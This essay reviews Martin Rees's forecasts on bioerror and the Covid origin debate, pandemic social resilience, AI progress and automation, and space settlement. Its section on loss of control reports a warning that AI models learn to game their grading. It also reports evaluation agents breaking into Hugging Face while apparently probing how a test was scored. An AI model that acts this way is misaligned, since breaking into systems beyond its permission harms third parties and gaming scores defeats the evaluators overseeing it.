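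The science writer Matt Ridley, author of a book on the origin of Covid, thought this was the wrong result. In *Wuhan wager*, published in The Spectator shortly before the deadline, he went through the list of agencies. The CDC had taken no position, several others had expressed no view, Public Health England no longer existed, and he thought the Chinese agency would never blame a Chinese laboratory. The rule therefore measured the agencies' willingness to speak and gave little information about the virus. Pinker himself wrote that winning would not resolve the scientific question.

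Ridley believed that Covid was exactly what Rees had predicted. He pointed out that the virus has a feature unknown in its closest relatives, that Wuhan scientists had been involved in a plan to add this feature to such viruses, and that nobody had found an infected animal that could explain the outbreak. The plan makes a laboratory origin more plausible, but it does not prove that anyone carried out the work.

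Both men had moved towards Ridley's view by then. Rees told him that the odds had "tilted in favor of the lab-origin of the virus". Pinker put the probability of a leak at 0.6, so although he won the bet, he thought he had probably been wrong about the event itself. Rees had also told Ridley that he hoped nobody would ever find out what happened in Wuhan, because identifying a villain would worsen relations between the United States and China.

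Even proof of a leak would support only part of Rees's argument. It would confirm his fear of bioerror and weaken Pinker's point that no such disaster had ever happened. But the Wuhan institute is a large, well-known research centre with a high-security laboratory, as easy for inspectors to find as a nuclear plant. An accident there would be little evidence of the danger from hobbyists or loners with small equipment, whom Rees considered so hard to police.

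### What officials say about the origin

Official bodies still disagree. WHO's expert group published its final report in June 2025, after more than three years of work. Its chair, Marietjie Venter, said that most scientific data supported an animal origin, according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19’s Origin* (2025). But the group could not get the data it needed to assess a laboratory accident, so her statement is weaker support for an animal origin than it sounds. The evidence that might have pointed to an accident was missing.

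American officials have moved in the opposite direction. *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reported that the agency had low confidence in this judgement. The CIA announced it about three weeks after the Metaculus question closed, and the judgement would not have counted anyway because the CIA is not a public health agency. Later that year, the White House stated the same conclusion without the doubt on a web page, *Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19* (2025).

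In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released more documents with a statement, ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. She treated a lab leak as established and accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious-disease institute, of influencing intelligence assessments to hide it. The statement went further than the documents appear to support, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*. The assessment, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found conditions that could have allowed an accident. This helps explain why some government experts took a leak seriously so early in the pandemic, but it is not evidence that one took place. In late July, Carlson (2026), in *Animal spillover?*, reported that the release of Fauci's pandemic diaries had revived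 the argument.

### Whether society held together

The pandemic was a more direct test of Rees's earlier claim to the Lords that a disease would overwhelm hospitals and leave society vulnerable to serious unrest before its fatality rate reached 1 per cent. Judging that claim doesn't require knowing the virus's origin.

He was right about hospitals. WHO later estimated that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's population. Even in Peru, one of the worst-hit countries, the official toll was about two-thirds of 1 per cent of the population. Yet hospitals in northern Italy ran short of intensive-care beds within weeks of the first outbreak there, and hospitals in Delhi ran out of oxygen in the spring of 2021.

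General disorder did not follow. Most people in Italy stayed at home when the government told them to, and shops continued to sell food. There was some unrest elsewhere, but it is hard to blame on overwhelmed hospitals. Dutch rioters in January 2021 were protesting against a curfew. In Peru, mass protests forced out an interim president in November 2020, but the protesters were angry that Congress had removed his predecessor.

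In his book, Rees had put the danger point even earlier, when fewer than 1 per cent of people were infected. England's official infection survey estimated that about 2 per cent of people had the virus at the start of January 2021. London's hospitals were under extreme pressure, but public order held. Hanson had correctly said that society would cope with 1 per cent infected.

Rees could defend his warning by pointing out that Covid-19 killed mostly older people, so power stations, farms and supermarkets could keep most of their staff. A virus that killed 1 per cent of working adults might have kept many more of them at home out of fear, which would have put much more strain on the supply networks that Rees considered fragile. This is a better defence than replying that he had only called societies "vulnerable", because a warning that weak is compatible with almost any outcome.

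### AI and the number of capable people

AI could raise both unknown numbers in Rees's argument, the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen and the chance that each attempt succeeds. Hong and colleagues tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Written advice apparently could not replace practical skill, which gives some support to Pinker's view that few people could carry out such a plan. But a trial of this size can miss a small effect, and in Rees's argument a small effect matters if it applies to enough people.

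The models have also improved since then. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, the AI company Anthropic treated it as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. That threshold concerns known kinds of weapons, while the higher one concerns new kinds. Anthropic's decision is consistent with the trial's result, because a newer model may help where an older one did not, and it may help a trained biologist more than a novice. In 2021, Rees and Pinker described "the real nightmare" as a deranged loner who already had expertise in biotechnology.

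## What Rees said about AI and posthuman life, and how it stands in 2026

In *Martin Rees on the Prospects for Humanity* (2018), a Future of Life Institute podcast released just before the book, Rees said that people should worry "far more about bio threats than about AI". But in his talks, given when the best-known AI systems played board games, he also made several claims about AI that were specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

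### Speed and "brute force"

Rees told the Lords that computers succeed by "brute force". They learn to translate by reading millions of pages of European Union documents and to recognise cats by processing millions of pictures, which is not how babies learn. He also said that AlphaGo Zero, a program from the London company DeepMind, had reached world-championship level at Go and chess in a few hours, starting from the rules alone. Rees (2019) repeated the example in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Society that April.

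AlphaGo Zero played only Go, but DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess. "Brute force" is a poor description of how it played. Silver and colleagues (2018) reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish, a conventional chess program, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost 6, because it had learned in training which moves were worth examining.

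Rees was right about the training. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second. It learned enough from playing so many games that it could search less when choosing a move.

Brute force is even less useful in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast program can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Nobody could find such a proof by trying every possibility, since there are about 10^3,398 possible texts of just 2,000 characters drawn from 50 symbols.

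The proof also counts against a stronger claim Rees made during the pandemic. In FUTURES Podcast's *Ensuring Humanity's Survival w/ Lord Martin Rees*, the host suggested that the next Einstein would be an AI. Rees disagreed, saying that "the ideas will still come from humans" and that machines would contribute speed. He imagined a machine working through the geometry of string theory, a candidate theory of the basic laws of physics, and printing out the correct mass of the proton. Physicists would know that the theory had some truth to it, even though nobody had had a moment of insight.

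That last point has held up better. OpenAI's proof has a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs, so a mathematician can know the conjecture is true before understanding why. Physics may still be harder for machines than mathematics, since an idea about nature has to agree with experiments as well as be logically consistent.

### Coding before plumbing

Rees expected machines to take over much of manufacturing and retail, along with routine legal work, accountancy, coding, medical diagnosis and even surgery. He thought plumbing and gardening would be among the hardest jobs to automate because they are seldom routine. In the House of Lords, he said machines could "replace" many white-collar jobs. Two months later, he told the American Philosophical Society that they could "supplement, if not replace" them.

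The milder wording fits programming at Anthropic. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) took that figure from a securities filing. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The engineers still have jobs, but they increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. Anthropic is an extreme case because it builds the tool and has a strong incentive to use it. The amount of useful work also may not have grown as much as the amount of code.

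Rees also mentioned radiography when he spoke to Powell. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa 2025) found that American programmes offered a record number of training places in radiology, although software could match doctors on many test images. Radiologists also talk to patients and colleagues, and someone has to take responsibility for the diagnosis. Lawyers are likewise responsible for their work, and in 2023 a New York judge fined two of them for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Households still hire human plumbers, although robots can mow lawns.

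Driverless cars have developed differently from how Rees expected. He told the Future of Life Institute that people might accept them in special motorway lanes, but perhaps never on ordinary roads in a traditional city. By November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The company's own analysis found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Rees may have been thinking of Cambridge's narrow lanes rather than the wide streets of Phoenix. But the cars have had trouble on motorways, which he expected to be easier. California barred them from freeways in November after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

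Rees wanted governments to redistribute the wealth that automation creates, preferably by paying for carers rather than through a universal income. He wanted many more carers, with better wages and higher status, because old people want someone with "real, not synthetic, empathy".

### Eyes, hands and common sense

Rees told the Lords that machines were "clumsy compared to children in sensing and interacting with the real world". They are still weak at seeing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Visual mistakes made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text.

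The lower score matters more for a robot. A machine that is right 97 per cent of the time would make five independent judgements and get all five right only 86 per cent of the time, and clearing a kitchen table takes many more than five. But Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so models probably make fewer mistakes in ordinary use.

The exam does not test manual skill. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robots cannot learn to handle objects skillfully just by watching videos of people, because the videos do not record touch.

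Rees argued that machines lack common sense because they learn from huge numbers of examples, while people do everything so slowly that a machine observing a household would be like a person watching trees grow. He told FUTURES Podcast that this raised doubts about whether machines would ever acquire it. He overlooked a shortcut that his own example of translation might have suggested. People had already written an enormous amount about how they behave, and language models could learn from that in months. No comparable archive exists of what fingers feel, so Brooks's objection has lasted better than Rees's.

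### The right to an explanation

Rees said that if an algorithm sends someone to prison, recommends surgery for them or gives them a poor credit rating, they should be able to learn the reasons and contest them. He thought people would be entitled to feel uneasy without this right, even if machines made better decisions on average.

Suppose officials get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, a machine gets 5 wrong, and an appeal based on proper reasons corrects half of all errors. Officials with appeals would leave 5 people wronged, the same number as the machine without appeals. The machine with appeals would leave 2 or 3. So better average accuracy is a reason to use the machine but not to drop the appeals.

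European law already included part of this right when Rees spoke. Since 2018, people in the EU have been able to demand human review of important decisions that a machine makes alone. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Britain relaxed its own limits on automated decisions in 2025 but kept the right to contest them. American courts have been less strict. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a judge consider a risk score at sentencing even though its maker kept the method secret.

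A right to be given reasons is useful only if someone can find them. A bank can explain a formula with twenty inputs, but an answer from a model with billions of adjustable numbers is much harder to trace. The model can write a plausible explanation afterwards, but that explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

### Pace and loss of control

Rees told the Lords that experts disagreed about how fast AI would advance. DeepMind's staff had become "even more bullish" after reaching a goal years earlier than they expected, while Brooks thought "real stupidity" would remain a greater worry than AI for decades. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), Rees had described the dispute as one about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel". Progress in mathematics and coding has since been closer to what DeepMind's staff expected, but progress in robots' ability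 to use their hands has been closer to what Brooks expected.

In the book, though not in the Lords, Rees discussed losing control of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human experts in almost every field. He asked whether a powerful AI would stay "docile" or "go rogue", and imagined one that infiltrated internet-connected devices and treated humans as encumbrances. He thought it would be hard to give an AI enough common sense to abandon a goal rather than violate ethical norms. But he gave no odds of losing control, and a few pages later he called the prospect of machines surpassing humans a cause for optimism.

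The Long Now Foundation's summary of Rees's talk mentions AI only as one of the threats in his earlier book. CSER's description of his Royal Institution talk, "Towards a Posthuman Future", presents AI as something that could help people overcome threats if they apply it wisely. Neither description mentions loss of control.

Rees was most direct when he told the Future of Life Institute that he did not "completely share these concerns about machines running away and taking over". He argued that evolution favoured aggression as well as intelligence, but people design computers, so a cleverer computer need not be an aggressive one. Pinker makes much the same argument in *Enlightenment Now*. The interviewer then asked about an AI that was extremely competent but badly designed, which is a harder case because such a machine could do great damage without being aggressive. Rees replied by talking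 about credit ratings and the hacking of driverless cars.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is worried about bad design of this kind. In Toronto in November 2026 he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). The fear is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If so, Rees's contrast between design and evolution no longer holds. Engineers design the training, but it works more like breeding dogs than building a bridge, because it strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour nobody wanted.

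In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. That supports Christiano's account of the motive, although a break-in at one company is far less serious than a takeover.

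Christiano's three years would also require very fast progress. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Someone who accepted that date could still share Christiano's worry about training, but would expect more time to fix it. Timing also mattered to Rees, who said that a computer that went rogue early would be bad news, while one under human control might help with other dangers.

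### From robots to posthumans

Rees was more relaxed about machines taking over in space. *Dinner with Lord Martin Rees Astronomer Royal and the Long Now Foundation* (2019), an attendee's notes on the San Francisco event, quotes him saying that change there would come fastest and "should worry us the least".

Rees first argued that progress in robotics weakens the practical case for sending people into space. The Curiosity rover on Mars might miss things that a geologist would notice, but he expected later robots to do much of a geologist's work and to build huge telescopes in orbit. He thought governments should stop paying for human spaceflight. The space shuttle failed twice in 135 launches. Many test pilots would accept that 1.5 per cent risk, yet each failure was a national trauma. He thought private companies could fly people more cheaply by taking volunteers who accepted a 10 or 20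 per cent risk. SpaceX has cut costs, but mainly by reusing rockets rather than taking more risks with crews.

Rees expected a few private adventurers to be living on Mars by 2100. So far they have stayed much closer to Earth. In September 2024 Jared Isaacman commanded a flight he had helped pay for, which included the first commercial spacewalk. The same year, the Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa cancelled his planned trip around the Moon, which Rees had mentioned as an adventure of this sort. In February 2026 Elon Musk said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon, because one on Mars would take more than twenty years. None of this rules out a small Martian base by 2100.

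Rees's claim that the settlers would be "beyond the clutches of our terrestrial regulators" is harder to believe. A small base would need spare parts, medicines and laboratory equipment from Earth, and governments could stop the ships carrying them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also requires states to supervise their private ventures in space. The settlers could ignore Earth only once they could make everything themselves, which would take far more people than a few thrill-seekers.

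Rees's views on biotechnology also make Mars less necessary to the argument. If nobody can enforce rules worldwide, people who want to redesign humans can do it on Earth. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in November 2018, a month after the book appeared. Settlers on Mars would have a stronger motive, since its gravity is 38 per cent of Earth's and its air is far too thin to breathe.

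The redesign would be slow. Rees told the Carnegie Council that scientists would first have to learn which combinations of genes affect a trait such as intelligence, and then how to synthesise a genome to match. He was sure they would manage both by 2050 "or a bit later", but on FUTURES Podcast he called both "a long way away". Editing an embryo changes the child, not the parent who is struggling to adapt. At 25 years a generation, a century would allow four rounds of experiments, and the settlers' own children would be the subjects. Nobody yet knows whether a human pregnancy would go normally in Martian gravity.

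Finally, the settlers might download themselves into machines. These would not need air, might prefer weightlessness and, being nearly immortal, could travel between stars. There is enough time for such journeys. At the Voyager 1 probe's speed of 17 kilometres a second, reaching the nearest star beyond the Sun would take about 75,000 years, and crossing the Galaxy would take about 1.8 billion, less than a third of the time the Sun has left. But nobody has built a machine that can repair itself for 75,000 years or knows how to copy a mind, and Rees asked in what sense a copy would still be "you".

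If robots suit space better than people do, engineers could also send intelligent machines directly from Earth, without waiting for settlers on Mars to turn into them. The progress of AI since 2018 makes this the more likely route.

Rees thought it mattered whether such machines would be conscious. He recalled that some readers of a newspaper article he had written welcomed the idea of minds deeper than ours, while others were sad to think that these might be "zombies", with nobody left to appreciate the beauty of nature. Whether the machines would be conscious also affects his use of Parfit's comparison, because losing a posthuman future is a much smaller loss if nobody would have been there to experience it.

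### The quarrel with Musk and Hawking

Rees supported the space pioneers but rejected the mass emigration from Earth that he said Musk and Stephen Hawking had promoted. The Long Now Foundation's *Seminar Highlight Martin Rees on Space Exploration* quotes him calling it "a dangerous delusion" to see space as an escape from Earth's problems. He said that even the top of Everest is more comfortable than anywhere in the solar system beyond Earth, and that dealing with climate change is a "doddle" compared with making Mars habitable.

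Population figures support Rees. World population grows by about 70 million a year, so about 190,000 people would have to leave Earth every day just to keep it level. At 100 passengers a ship, that would take about 1,900 launches a day.

But Musk's main argument is that a second settlement would let humanity survive an extinction on Earth. *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017) proposes a self-sustaining city of about a million people on Mars for this purpose. Hawking also wanted to spread people out so that one disaster could not kill everyone. Rees has reason to take this seriously because he regards extinction as incomparably worse than a disaster with survivors. His comparison with Everest suggests a better reply. Even after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, Earth still had breathable air and liquid water, so shelters here could protect people against many of the same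 disasters far more cheaply than a city on Mars.

### What Rees has said since

On FUTURES Podcast, Rees said there was "a bit too much hype" about AI, though he did not doubt its long-term direction. He wanted people to stay involved in decisions that machines might otherwise make alone. In an article listed on Scientific American's *Martin Rees* page, he suggests that human intelligence may be a brief phase before machines take over, so most aliens may be artificial. He had already said at the Long Now event that any alien intelligence people found would probably be electronic.

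Rees later put more emphasis on AI's nearer future, but it is less clear that he changed his mind about an AI takeover. Digital Science's *Professor Lord Martin Rees on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) introduces a short film in which he discusses the "transformative rise" of AI in science and society. In an undated podcast summary on CSER's website, the interviewer describes AI as one of the risks Rees places foremost. That would be a change from 2018, when he ranked it well below biotechnology, but the wording is the interviewer's.

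The Better Futures Programme's *Existential Risks (and Hopes)* (2026) reports that Rees spoke about the century's existential risks and the grounds for hope at a dinner at Downing College, Cambridge, on 18 March 2026. His next advertised talk was at the Cambridge Union on 2 April. The Cambridge Festival listing, *The world in 2050 and far beyond with Professor Martin Rees*, gives his subject as his "vision for the future of humanity and science" and does not mention AI. He had used the same title, without the word "far", at Harvard in 2014.
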